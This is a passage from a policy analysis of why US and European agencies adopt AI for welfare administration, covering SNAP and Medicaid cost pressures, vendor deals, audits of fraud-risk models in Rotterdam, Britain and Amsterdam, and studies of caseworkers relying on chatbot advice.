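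The ACLU of Michigan has asked whether the state went through this process. Its letter of 30 July, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), requests anything the state sent USDA for approval or, if it sent nothing, the reasons why. It also requests test results, records of false or fabricated outputs, and documents showing whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its conclusion. The letter does not allege that Michigan skipped the approval. But when journalists asked about safeguards in March, the state answered that its own technology department had approved the tools, which does not show whether it sought USDA approval. Michigan has a particular reason to answer that question because its MiDAS system wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud.

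SNAP law requires merit personnel, meaning civil servants hired and promoted on merit, to decide who gets benefits, though contractors can already help with tasks such as screening applications. USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), dated 14 May, invited states to propose trials in which other staff would make the decisions too. The document does not mention AI. But if a state used it to hand decisions to a contractor, the same company could supply both the software that flags a case and the person who checks the flag. By contrast, Indiana kept the final decision under its contract with IBM.

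### Do states that owe nothing buy less AI?

If the cost shift is driving these purchases, states that may owe money in fiscal 2028 should buy more AI than other states. All five places in the table of purchases are in such states. This is weak evidence, because 35 of the 51 jurisdictions (the 50 states and the District of Columbia) are in that position. If five of the 51 had bought AI at random, the chance of all five being among the 35 would be about one in seven. Journalists have probably also looked hardest at states with large bills, so purchases there are more likely to be reported.

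States were already automating SNAP before the cost shift. The February 2025 guidance lists eight that had done so. Kentucky has the most entries, with four, and owes nothing because its error rate is 4.70%. Georgia, Illinois and New Mexico are also on the list and have qualified for the delay. In the same document, USDA suggests that such technology could help states with workload and staffing problems. That is compatible with the rival explanation that agencies automate because they are short of people, but it doesn't show why these eight did so.

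However, the earlier systems answered questions, read documents and processed reports from households whose circumstances hadn't changed, while the tools in Michigan and Nevada look for payment errors, which the new penalty is based on. The cost shift may therefore have affected what states automate more than whether they automate. Kentucky's low error rate might also be partly a result of its automation. In that case, the states that owe nothing would be those that adopted automation early for other reasons.

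The best evidence that the penalty matters is what officials have said about it. Florida's budget requires the vendor to reduce errors "to a level that eliminates the state share of liability". A spokesperson for Michigan's department said its tool was part of preparing for the new law, though also part of a wider effort to improve accuracy. Cantrelle said that Nevada wanted to get below 6%. Nevada and West Virginia are both less than a percentage point above that threshold, and the theory predicts that such states should be the most eager to buy. Michigan and Florida are much further away, so distance from a threshold isn't the only factor.

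Vendors have also used the penalty to sell their products. John Maynard of SAS said the company's product had gone from "nice-to-have" to "must-have". SAS has lobbied Florida's legislators, and Garcia lists Deloitte, Gainwell Technologies and Anthropic among the other companies selling AI to reduce SNAP errors. The chief executive of Maximus, a large government contractor, told investors he was hopeful that the urgency over SNAP would lead states to buy. These sales efforts may explain why so many states have considered the same kind of product at the same time.

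APHSA, which represents state agencies, surveyed 39 states and found them investing in training, analysis of the causes of errors, modernisation and automation. It did not report whether states with larger bills were buying more. USDA could probably find out, since states must ask for its approval before using AI. Comparing the dates of those requests with each state's error rate would show whether the states with the most to lose moved first. If the postponement passes and requests continue at the same rate, cheaper technology or vendors' persistence would seem to explain them better than the deadline.

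It is easier to judge whether these systems are immature than why states bought them. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls them untested. That is fair for Florida, which has yet to show a working system, but New York City is running a test. Michigan reviewed thousands of real cases without publishing a false positive rate, so on the public evidence its tool fails the first test for maturity.

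### Paperwork and falling enrolment

States have other ways to reduce what they owe, and some are much quicker than adopting software. A state's bill is a percentage of the benefits it pays, so it falls whenever people leave the programme, even if the error rate stays the same. Bergh and Rosenbaum give the example of a state that is billed $200 million but can afford only $100 million. Since federal rules largely fix who is eligible and for how much, the state would have to use red tape to remove about half of its participants.

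Arizona has come closest to doing this. After the law passed, it required applicants to prove who lived in their household, even when officials had no reason to doubt them. Some people said they had to find someone to sign a statement that nobody else lived in their home. The state had recently laid off hundreds of eligibility workers, so people with the right documents often couldn't get through on the phone for their interview. ProPublica reported that more than 400,000 people, nearly 47% of those on SNAP in Arizona, had lost benefits, including about 180,000 children. Florida had the next largest drop, at under 16%. Arizona now requires proof of who lives in a household only when there is a reason for doubt.

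Arizona may owe about $200 million, so each further 10% fall in its caseload would save it around $20 million a year. That is 20 times the price of Nevada's software, and extra forms cost very little.

Illinois and Georgia now require most households to renew their benefits twice as often. States under sanctions in the 1990s also made working families renew more often, and some of those families dropped out. Both Illinois and Georgia qualified for the delay, so neither owes anything in fiscal 2028. But Illinois announced its change in October 2025, eight months before USDA published the error rates that qualified it for the delay. States had to act on what they feared they would owe, which makes it harder to test the effects of the cost shift by comparing what they eventually owed. Without a postponement, Illinois could owe $650 million in fiscal 2029 if its error rate has fallen below the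 threshold for the delay.

The number of people on SNAP nationally has fallen by about 5.7 million since the law passed, to its lowest level in 17 years, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Shouldn't Ignore Worsening Hunger Crisis in Year-End Funding Package*. The think tank estimates that 2 million of the 5.7 million are children. A stronger economy doesn't explain the fall. Corinth (2026) notes in *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* that unemployment rose from 4.1% to 4.3% between June 2025 and April 2026, while the number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9%.

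It is unclear how much of this decline is due to the cost shift. The same law extended work requirements, removed many immigrants from the programme and changed how states count utility costs. During the 43-day government shutdown that followed, USDA first told states to pay nothing for November, then told them to recalculate every household's benefit. A House committee aide told Cameron that reforms such as the work requirements had saved more than $11 billion in fiscal 2026, and presented this as a success. Some of the people who left were no longer eligible under the new rules, while others were still eligible but were removed because of state paperwork. The decline already exceeds what Congress's budget office projected for the whole law, which Bergh and Rosenbaum take as a sign that states are losing people the law did not target.

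AI has played little visible part in these losses. Scripps News' *Trump-backed SNAP changes lead to sharp cuts in food assistance* (2026) attributes them to work rules, stricter checks and administrative backlogs, and the steepest fall came in a state that relied on forms and overloaded phone lines. But the losses will make any later harm from AI harder to detect. If a tool in Michigan or Florida starts to turn away eligible families, the effect will be hard to separate from a decline already under way and will not show up in the payment error rate.

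## Surveys of officials: the Medicaid deadline and the strain on councils

The 2025 law that made states liable for part of SNAP also requires most of them to check whether adults on Medicaid are working. The checks must start on 1 January 2027, although states with too many Medicaid payment errors won't face penalties until October 2029. Researchers surveyed the officials in charge while they were preparing, so there is unusually good evidence of how officials describe their plans.

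### A duty with a start date

The requirement covers people aged 19 to 64 who qualify through Medicaid's expansion to more low-income adults, in 42 states and the District of Columbia. They must work or volunteer for 80 hours a month, study at least half-time, or earn at least $580 a month. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Implementing Costly Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists seven ways to comply and nine exempt groups, including people the law calls medically frail. States must check when someone applies and then every six months, rather than once a year as before.

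States can use payroll records to settle the easier cases. In focus groups held by KFF, a health policy research non-profit, officials from eight states estimated that matching databases could settle 60% to 80% of current enrollees' cases (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026, *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready*). The Congressional Budget Office expected an early version of the work requirement to cover 18.5 million people. If the officials' estimate held nationally, between 3.7 and 7.4 million people would still need their cases settled another way, including gig workers, volunteers and people whose illness doesn't appear in any medical claim. Many of the products that vendors are offering states would automate this remaining work.

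States had 18 months between the signing of the law and the start date, but they knew the rules for much less of that time. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, published its detailed rule on 1 June 2026, and states had to send notices to enrollees by 31 August. Pradhan and Liss (2026), in *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems*, reported that the rule upended months of work on state computer systems. Oregon's health authority said the rule differed significantly from earlier guidance and might force it to reprogram, according to Axios' *New Medicaid work rules set off clash with states* (2026).

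On 13 November CMS gave states until 1 July 2027 to start refusing or removing people, as ABC News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026) reported. States must still check people from January. This is better than an ordinary hold-harmless period, which protects only the agency, because a state that takes the extra time can run its software on real cases for six months without anyone losing coverage for failing the work requirement. Arkansas had already planned something similar, checking people from July 2026 but removing nobody until January.

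The offer came seven weeks before the deadline, too late to change which products most states had chosen. States have until 11 December to decide whether to accept it. By late November about a dozen had said they would use the extra time, while Iowa, which was due to start on 1 December, had refused it, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026).

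Nebraska's early results show why a trial period could matter. The state started in May, and more than nine in ten people due for renewal in July and August qualified. Of the 533 it refused, only 43 had failed to meet the requirement. Most of the others had not shown that they were working or exempt, and it isn't clear from the preliminary figures how many of them were eligible.

### Federal money makes software cheaper than staff

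Congress gave states $200 million for the preparations. It split half equally, at less than $2 million per state, and the other half according to how many residents the requirement covers. The Associated Press examined budget projections from more than 25 states and found that technology and staff would probably cost more than $1 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's Medicaid work mandates are meant to save money* (2026). Maryland expected to spend $32 million, Kentucky $46 million, Colorado $51 million and Arizona $65 million. CT Mirror (2025) reported that the cost in New York could reach $500 million.

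These totals overstate what the states will pay, because the federal government has long shared the cost of running Medicaid, at different rates for different kinds of work.

| What the state buys | Federal share | State's cost for every $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Building or improving an eligibility system | 90% | $100,000 |
| Running the system and paying eligibility workers | 75% | $250,000 |
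| Outreach, appeals and most other administration | 50% | $500,000 |

Missouri planned to spend $32 million on technology and $12.5 million on about 120 extra workers. If all of it qualified for the rates above, the state would pay about $3.2 million for the technology and $3.1 million for the workers. So a state dollar buys two and a half times as much new software as staff time. This would favour automation even without a deadline or penalty. Appeals, which have to work before a system counts as mature, cost the state the most.

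Georgia already had its own work requirement. In four and a half years it spent $54 million on administering the scheme, twice what it spent on medical care under it. Almost all of the $54 million went on changing computer systems. The federal government paid 88% of the administrative cost, and Georgia might have chosen something simpler if it had been spending only its own money.

### What Medicaid officials told KFF

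KFF and the Georgetown center surveyed Medicaid officials in 42 states and the District of Columbia between January and March 2026. Six states (Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma) planned to use AI to carry out the work requirement, and another 21 had not decided. *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements*, by KFF's newsroom, KFF Health News, names the states behind some of the answers.

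| Task for the AI | States planning it |
|---|---|
| Processing documents | 5 |
| Matching people's records across databases | 5 |
| Helping eligibility staff | 4 |
| Automating back-office steps | 3 |
| Dealing directly with claimants | 3 (Arkansas, Missouri, Oklahoma) |
| Searching medical claims for evidence of frailty | 2 (Maryland, New Mexico) |

Most of these tasks involve collecting and checking proof, whereas the SNAP tools in Michigan and Nevada look for payment errors. If most people lose coverage over paperwork, as in Nebraska, a tool that reads photographed payslips correctly and alerts the sender when a photo is too blurred might prevent wrongful denials. *H*, the expected harm in the adoption inequality, could then be negative. A tool that misreads payslips would cause wrongful denials instead, and a state can't know which kind it has bought until it measures the errors.

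The officials said more about obstacles than about reasons. When asked what made it hard to connect to new databases, 29 named lack of time, 27 the continuing cost and 22 a shortage of staff. An earlier KFF survey of 42 states found the same worries. In KFF's *Challenges with Implementing Work Requirements* (2025), some officials said that rushed schedules make contracts more expensive and errors more likely.

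The deadline seems to have kept states away from new products. Choosing a new vendor through a competitive process typically takes too long, and in many states officials have little time to ask the legislature for money. Thirty states planned to rely on existing vendors, and 16 of the 30 used Deloitte. Six planned to use both existing and new vendors, and none planned to use only new vendors. Officials in the focus groups also worried that new products were untested and might not work as described. They did not mention AI by name, but many of these products use it.

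This goes against the simple version of the theory, in which a short deadline makes an agency adopt an untested tool. Buying a tool takes time, so a deadline can be too short even for hasty adoption. A state that stays with its existing vendor may still adopt AI carelessly. The vendor can add AI to a system that already makes mistakes, such as the one Deloitte built for Tennessee, and the state may examine an addition to a current contract less closely than a new product.

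Penalties affected what officials said more directly. Some in the focus groups were considering the coming Medicaid error penalties as they reprogrammed their systems, and said they might be more cautious about which data they accept. This caution is about the errors the state pays for. Most states wanted to let people declare themselves medically frail when no data were available, but a state worried about auditors might ask for a doctor's form instead. Some sick people would then lose coverage because they couldn't get the form.

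### What existing vendors charge, and their discounts

Vendors' estimates for five states came to at least $45.6 million, according to documents obtained for KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*. The largest was for Iowa, where Accenture runs the eligibility system. In March 2025, Accenture estimated that checking work status would cost up to $7 million. By July, after the federal law passed, it estimated $20.3 million for the work requirement and the law's other Medicaid changes. Some of the increase reflects those additional changes, so the short deadline can't account for all of it. Deloitte estimated about $6 million for Medicaid changes in Wisconsin and at least $12 million for changes in Illinois. Kentucky approved its first $1.6 million on an emergency basis.

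On 29 January 2026 CMS announced that ten companies had pledged more than $600 million in free and discounted products and services. CMS's *Medicaid Technology Companies Pledge $600M in Savings to Support Community Engagement* (2026) names Accenture, Acentra Health, Conduent, Curam by Merative, Deloitte, Gainwell, GDIT, Maximus, Optum and RedMane. All ten already had contracts for state Medicaid eligibility systems. According to Healthcare Dive, the offers include fixed fees for upgrades, cheaper licences and free extras such as fraud monitoring.

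Dan Brillman, the CMS official in charge of Medicaid, said most of the savings would go to states, but the federal matching rates make this doubtful. A $1 million discount on building a system saves the state $100,000 and the federal government $900,000, and even at the lowest matching rate the state keeps half. Brillman could be right if many of the discounts apply to work these rates don't cover, such as changes to SNAP systems, or if he was counting the savings before the federal government took its share.

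It is also unclear how many discounts states have received. Vermont's deputy commissioner, Adaline Strumolo, said that Optum's offer was for a module the state couldn't use without moving to a new system. Asked whether Optum had offered other discounts, she answered "not explicitly". Wisconsin and Kentucky would not tell KFF Health News whether Deloitte had reduced its prices.

The discounts do little about the shortage of time, which states cited more often than cost. They may favor existing vendors, because a newcomer has to win a contract and also compete with free extras. But the officials KFF surveyed mainly gave the timetable as the reason for their choice of vendor, so most would probably have stayed with their current one without the discounts. CMS is also trying to make it easier for new vendors to join a federal list of pre-negotiated prices that states can buy from.

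The effect may be greater later. The companies promised reduced rates through 2028, and the penalties for Medicaid errors start in October 2029, so a state that accepts a free fraud-monitoring tool now could be paying full price when the penalties begin. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), in *Assessing the Medicaid Work Requirement Vendor Landscape*, warns that depending on a single vendor can raise costs and make the vendor harder to hold accountable. It advises states to consider the overall cost and not just the discount.

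### Counties and health plans

County governments run SNAP in ten states, and nine of them pass some or all of the non-federal cost of running it to the counties. The ten states have 14.6 million SNAP participants, about a third of the national total, and their counties spend about $1.7 billion a year of local money on running the programme, according to FRAC. North Dakota pays the whole non-federal share itself. California, Colorado, Minnesota, Ohio, Virginia and Wisconsin split it with their counties, and in New York, New Jersey and North Carolina the counties pay all of it. When the federal share fell in October 2026, counties in those last three states went from paying $50 of every $100 in running costs to being liable for $75, unless their state helped.

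The Medicaid work requirement adds to this. North Carolina's counties also decide who qualifies for Medicaid. *Work requirement deadlines strain state capability* (Akin, 2026) reports that state officials estimated the changes would cost just over $30 million a year for county operations and $13.2 million a year for the state's own administration. About 70% of the recurring cost is therefore for county work.

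Both KFF surveys questioned state officials, so they don't show what county officials think of AI. Where a state buys the software and a county employs the caseworkers, the county has to staff the phones when the software sends out confusing letters. A county might therefore object to a tool that a state official finds attractive, or it might want one that saves its workers time. New York City has been testing its own SNAP tool, and local governments in New York State pay the whole non-federal share. That fits the idea that cost shifts lead local bodies to automate, but it is only one case.

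States can also pass penalties to the private health plans that cover people on Medicaid. Kentucky legislators have backed a bill to fine plans that fail to collect accurate data on their members. In California, a health plan uses AI to schedule appointments and remind members to complete their paperwork, and says the AI does the work of 40 employees at a fraction of the cost, according to Kreidler (2026), in *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns*. States generally pay such plans for each member, so a plan also loses income when a member is wrongly cut off. The California plan's AI is meant to prevent these wrongful denials.

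### AI note-taking in British social work

British councils are under financial pressure because they must by law balance their budgets and social care takes up a large part of their spending. Many have bought tools that record conversations between social workers and clients and draft the written record, although they face no national penalty for not doing so. For *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, interviewed about 40 social workers from 17 English and Scottish councils.

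Many of the social workers liked the tools because they spent less time on paperwork and could pay more attention to the person in front of them. They also described mistakes, including a draft that suggested a client had thought about suicide when the client had said nothing of the kind. Social workers are responsible for catching such errors, and the time they spent checking varied widely.

These interviews are better evidence of why staff use the tools than of why councils bought them. A finance director might have approved the purchase hoping to employ fewer people, while the social workers saw only less typing. If a council cuts staff to match the time saved, social workers will have less time to check the drafts, and the error rate the council measured in a pilot with less time pressure may no longer apply.

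### Which reasons officials name

| Who is speaking | What they said | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State officials in KFF's focus groups | They want tools that reduce caseworkers' workload | Staffing |
| Missouri's government | AI could help with documents, data matching and customer service | Staffing and service |
| California health plan | AI does the work of 40 employees and helps members stay covered | Cost and service |
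| British social workers | Less paperwork and more attention to clients | Staffing and service |
| Allison Buffett, a policy analyst | The 2025 law has helped push states into using AI | The mandate |
| Two Stanford researchers | States turn to AI because of short timelines and limited staff | Deadline and staffing |

The people closest to the tools mostly talk about workload and service. Buffett, who spoke to Axios, is an outside observer. So are the researchers whose journal article Stanford Health Policy discusses in *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout*. State officials mentioned the deadline constantly, but usually as something that stopped them from doing more.

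The deadline could still be important despite this difference. KFF asked which states planned to use AI and for what, but not why. Officials would also have little reason to tell researchers that they were buying a tool they hadn't tested because they had run out of time, especially since KFF names the states. Staffing is not really a separate reason, because the mandate doubles the number of renewals and so creates much of the shortage that officials cite.

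KFF's survey of AI plans covered only states subject to the work requirement. A stronger survey would also include states without it, such as Texas and Alabama. If a similar share of those states planned to use AI for Medicaid paperwork, the deadline would look less important.

Three of the six states planning to use AI were in different circumstances. Missouri had a backlog of about 900,000 renewals, which fits the idea that need drives adoption, though it asked for extra staff as well as technology. Maryland received a $1.2 million grant from a non-profit fund to lead several states in developing an open-source tool, which looks more like adoption with spare money. Arkansas expected its existing vendor contract to cover many of the changes with little effect on its Medicaid budget and had already run a work requirement in 2018 and 2019, so it was probably under less pressure than most.

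## Audits and trials: how well the systems worked when they went live

Few people on benefits commit fraud, so even a fairly accurate tool can flag more honest people than dishonest ones. Suppose 300 of an agency's 10,000 cases (3%) are fraudulent, and a tool catches 80% of the frauds but also flags 10% of the honest cases. It would flag 240 frauds and 970 honest people, so about four out of five flags would be wrong. That share depends heavily on the fraud rate and the tool's accuracy.

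| Share of cases that are fraudulent | Frauds the tool catches | Honest cases it flags | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 80% | 10% | 240 | 970 | 80% |
| 3% | 95% | 10% | 285 | 970 | 77% |
| 3% | 80% | 1% | 240 | 97 | 29% |
| 21% | 80% | 10% | 1,680 | 790 | 32% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 4,000 | 500 | 11% |

Catching more fraud barely raises the share of flagged people who have done something wrong. Flagging fewer honest people raises it a lot, but agencies usually do this by flagging fewer cases overall, so they also miss more fraud. The share of fraud among the people checked also affects test results. Agencies often build and test tools on past investigations, where perhaps half the people had done something wrong, since officials only investigated people they already suspected. The same tool could be right about 89% of the people it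 flags in those files and 20% of those it flags among ordinary claimants.

Michigan eventually concluded that 93% of the MiDAS fraud findings it reviewed were not fraud. Neither Michigan nor Nevada has published a false positive rate for its new food assistance tool, so the best evidence comes from places where outsiders or researchers have tested similar systems.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, each labelled by whether they had committed fraud. The model consists of 500 decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions about a person, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It uses 315 pieces of information, including language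 skills, past relationships and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to send in documents, but investigators searched the homes of others.

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries to obtain a system like this. Only Rotterdam released the model itself. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts of it in a web file. The file's code turned out to contain the real records, without names.

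Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, describe how the reporters tested the model with the magazine WIRED. They first compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. Then they made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and left everything else unchanged. Any difference between the copies came from gender alone. They found that:

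- Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high score when nothing else differed.
- People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to get one as people with strong Dutch.
- People with money problems were more than twice as likely to get one as people without them.
- A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get one as a single Dutch man.

Some of these groups may have broken the rules more often, so the differences don't prove that the model was wrong about them. The reporters could not check because the city withheld the outcomes of its investigations. The model's treatment of young people is easier to fault. Age affected the score more than anything else, and being young raised it, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

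The model was also not very accurate. Rotterdam's evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. In a random sample, 21% of recipients had broken a rule, which could mean no more than failing to report a change. If "50% better" means finding one and a half times as many such people, about 315 of every 1,000 people the city selected had broken a rule and 685 had not. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, because 105 extra findings per 1,000 investigations could be worthwhile for a city that keeps what it saves on welfare. But much of the burden fell on the people it investigated for no reason.

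By the definition of an immature system, Rotterdam did better on the error rate than many agencies, because it had a random sample to compare with. But it had not established whether the model was equally accurate for different groups. Its code included a test for over-represented groups. The city told reporters it had not used that test, but said similar internal checks had found bias it could not remove. The model did worse on appeals, because people can't dispute a score they don't know about. WIRED reports that the city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

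The Dutch system of fixed budgets had let Rotterdam keep all its welfare savings since 2006, but the city did not start using the model until 2017. The budget may have made a weak tool look worthwhile, but it doesn't explain the timing.

### Housing Benefit checks in Britain

Britain's Housing Benefit risk score is simpler than Rotterdam's model and uses no machine learning. The DWP calculates it from a claimant's age, gender, savings, tenancy, number of dependants and similar facts. The score estimates how likely the claimant's entitlement is to fall, so it does not identify people who are receiving too little. When the national scheme began, the department flagged the 400,000 claims with the highest scores, and councils checked as many of them as the department had paid for.

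In DWP's pilot of the score, 64% of the claims it flagged as high risk did contain errors. After the national launch, the figure was 37% in 2020–21, 34% in 2021–22 and 37% in 2022–23, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), which used data the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained under freedom of information law. About two thirds of the claims flagged after the launch were therefore correct, and councils had checked more than 200,000 people whose benefit did not need to change.

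The tool was only a little more than half as accurate in national use as it had been in a pilot on real claims. DWP has not explained the drop. The pilot involved only 16 councils, and a national scheme probably extends to claims with lower scores, fewer of which are wrong. The pandemic may also have made a difference.

The figures count wrong awards, which can be honest mistakes or underpayments, so they do not measure fraud. They may also exaggerate how many awards were wrong, because DWP's instructions let a council count a review as successful if it ended the claim after the claimant did not send in the requested information. Some of those people may have been entitled to the money. The Dutch business case had a similar problem with parents who never came to the counter.

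Central government paid for the checks rather than passing the cost down to councils. DWP originally gave councils £21.43 per review, assuming each would take 57 minutes including appeals and debt collection, although councils in the pilot said the review itself took 24 minutes. At £21.43 each, 200,000 unnecessary reviews cost about £4.3 million, close to the £4.4 million that The Guardian reports. DWP allocated £4.05 million in the first year, when councils could opt out, and made the scheme compulsory from 2021, according to DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative funding* (2020). DWP can take money back from councils that do too few reviews.

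The reviews burdened claimants in other ways. In Hampshire, Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* warns people that the council will suspend their claim if they do not complete the review within a month. It also says that being selected does not mean they are suspected of anything. This makes the letter less accusing, but someone who is in hospital when it arrives could still fall behind with the rent. A 2023 inquiry by the UK's data protection regulator, which covered 11 councils, found no evidence that such tools had harmed claimants.

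The scheme still saved public money. In 2021–22 every £1 spent on full reviews returned £2.71. Assuming the same average saving on each wrong award, the reviews would have covered their cost even if only one flagged claim in eight had been wrong. An agency that looks only at its budget could therefore accept seven unnecessary checks for each useful one.

The score now matters much less. Most people still on Housing Benefit are pensioners, and DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2026* (2025) no longer requires councils to follow the order of the scores. It pays them £26.44 for each of 368,104 reviews, or about £9.7 million in total. DWP has meanwhile adopted machine learning for Universal Credit, a larger benefit. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the department's own analyses found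 statistically significant bias in a model that scores nearly a million claims for advance payments a year.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam has the same kind of welfare budget as Rotterdam, but it tested its tool far more thoroughly and then gave it up. Amsterdam's caseworkers screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who find nothing wrong in more than half of cases. The city began designing the tool, Smart Check, in 2019 to do the screening instead, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them.

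The city chose a type of model that let staff see how it reached its results. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which had found a problem. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the training files were very unlike the ones the tool would screen.

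The testing had three stages:

1. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be false positives than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.
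2. The city changed how much weight each past case carried in training. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.
3. In 2023 it used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, where a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The live results were worse. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at choosing whom to flag. The bias had also reversed. Dutch people were now more likely to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model with the city's help. The article suggests that the model flagged too many people because errors were so common in the training files, and that the city could have fixed this problem by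 raising the score needed for a flag, but the bias was harder to explain.

Some of the gap between men and women may have been chance. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. A gap at least that large would appear about 15% of the time if the model treated both groups alike. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, which was reasonable on these numbers. The pilot's design also made its results harder to interpret. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would have left the city with no direct comparison between the two.

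A larger pilot could not have made the model fair in every sense. One definition of fairness requires the model to wrongly flag the same share of each group, and another requires its flags to be equally reliable for each group. A model generally can't satisfy both if one group really makes more errors than another. Amsterdam chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. Correcting for nationality then widened the gap between full-time parents and other people.

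In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. Several things made that possible:

- The city had decided in advance what the pilot had to show, namely that the model was unbiased and better than caseworkers.
- It had spent only about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.
- Its forecast that the model would save €2.4 million a year appeared in an internal document, and there is no sign that the city had already counted on the money in its budget.
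- Caseworkers could go back to screening applications as before.
- Groot Wassink expected criticism if he continued with a biased tool. The childcare benefits scandal was still recent, and a council of welfare recipients and advocates had opposed the project from the start.

Robodebt's pilot had also gone badly, but by then the national budget already included its expected savings. Amsterdam's tool also saved no one any work, which made it easier to give up than a biased tool that had halved the number of investigations.

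Ending the pilot did not remove bias from the process, because the city returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thinks ending it let the city avoid dealing with that bias. The advocate Hans de Zwart thought it wrong to judge people by others' past behaviour, however well the model worked. He asked why the city did not build a model to find people who were missing out on welfare.

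### When caseworkers get advice from AI

Officials often defend these tools by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Researchers have begun to test how well people make such decisions when they use language models.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Experts who had audited SNAP cases helped write the questions and checked the answers. A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions beforehand so they could control how many were wrong. The chatbot's accuracy varied between caseworkers, from 53% to 100%.

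| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average, because the questions were hard and caseworkers got half of them wrong without help. But on the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion reduced caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds.

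Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions they scored 65% even when every suggestion was correct, so they rejected about a third of the right answers. With a chatbot that was at least 80% accurate, they scored lower on average than they would have by copying its every answer. Human review therefore let some errors through and introduced others. The chatbot that inspired the study was right about 85% of the time, so an office using it could expect both problems.

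These caseworkers help people apply for many programmes but do not decide claims. Government eligibility workers know SNAP's rules better and would probably score higher without help, which would leave the chatbot less to add. More than a third of the participants also failed an attention check, though staff in busy offices may be no more attentive. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of the real chatbot alongside the experiment. Staff in the pilot tended to use the chatbot less over time.

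Evidence from medicine suggests that people accept wrong advice partly because it cites sources that seem to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), advice from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 71% to 83%. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. The rate was 35% when the model cited a source that seemed to support its answer and 92% when it did not. A benefits tool that quotes a real regulation beside a wrong conclusion could therefore be more persuasive than one that quotes nothing, even though vendors may present citations as a safeguard.

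Colorado tested a language model on the work of officials who decide unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an official must ask both more questions before deciding. Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a tool that suggested topics and drafted those questions (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). They tested it on real past cases inside the state's secure computer system, where mistakes could not affect anyone. Some officials worked with the tool and others without it, and the state's quality reviewers rated the results.

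Officials liked the tool, and the questions written in the trial were much better than those in the historical files. But officials without the tool did just as well, and just as quickly. The tool may have made work more consistent between officials. It is unclear why the officials without AI also beat the historical record, but they may have taken more care because they knew someone would review their work.

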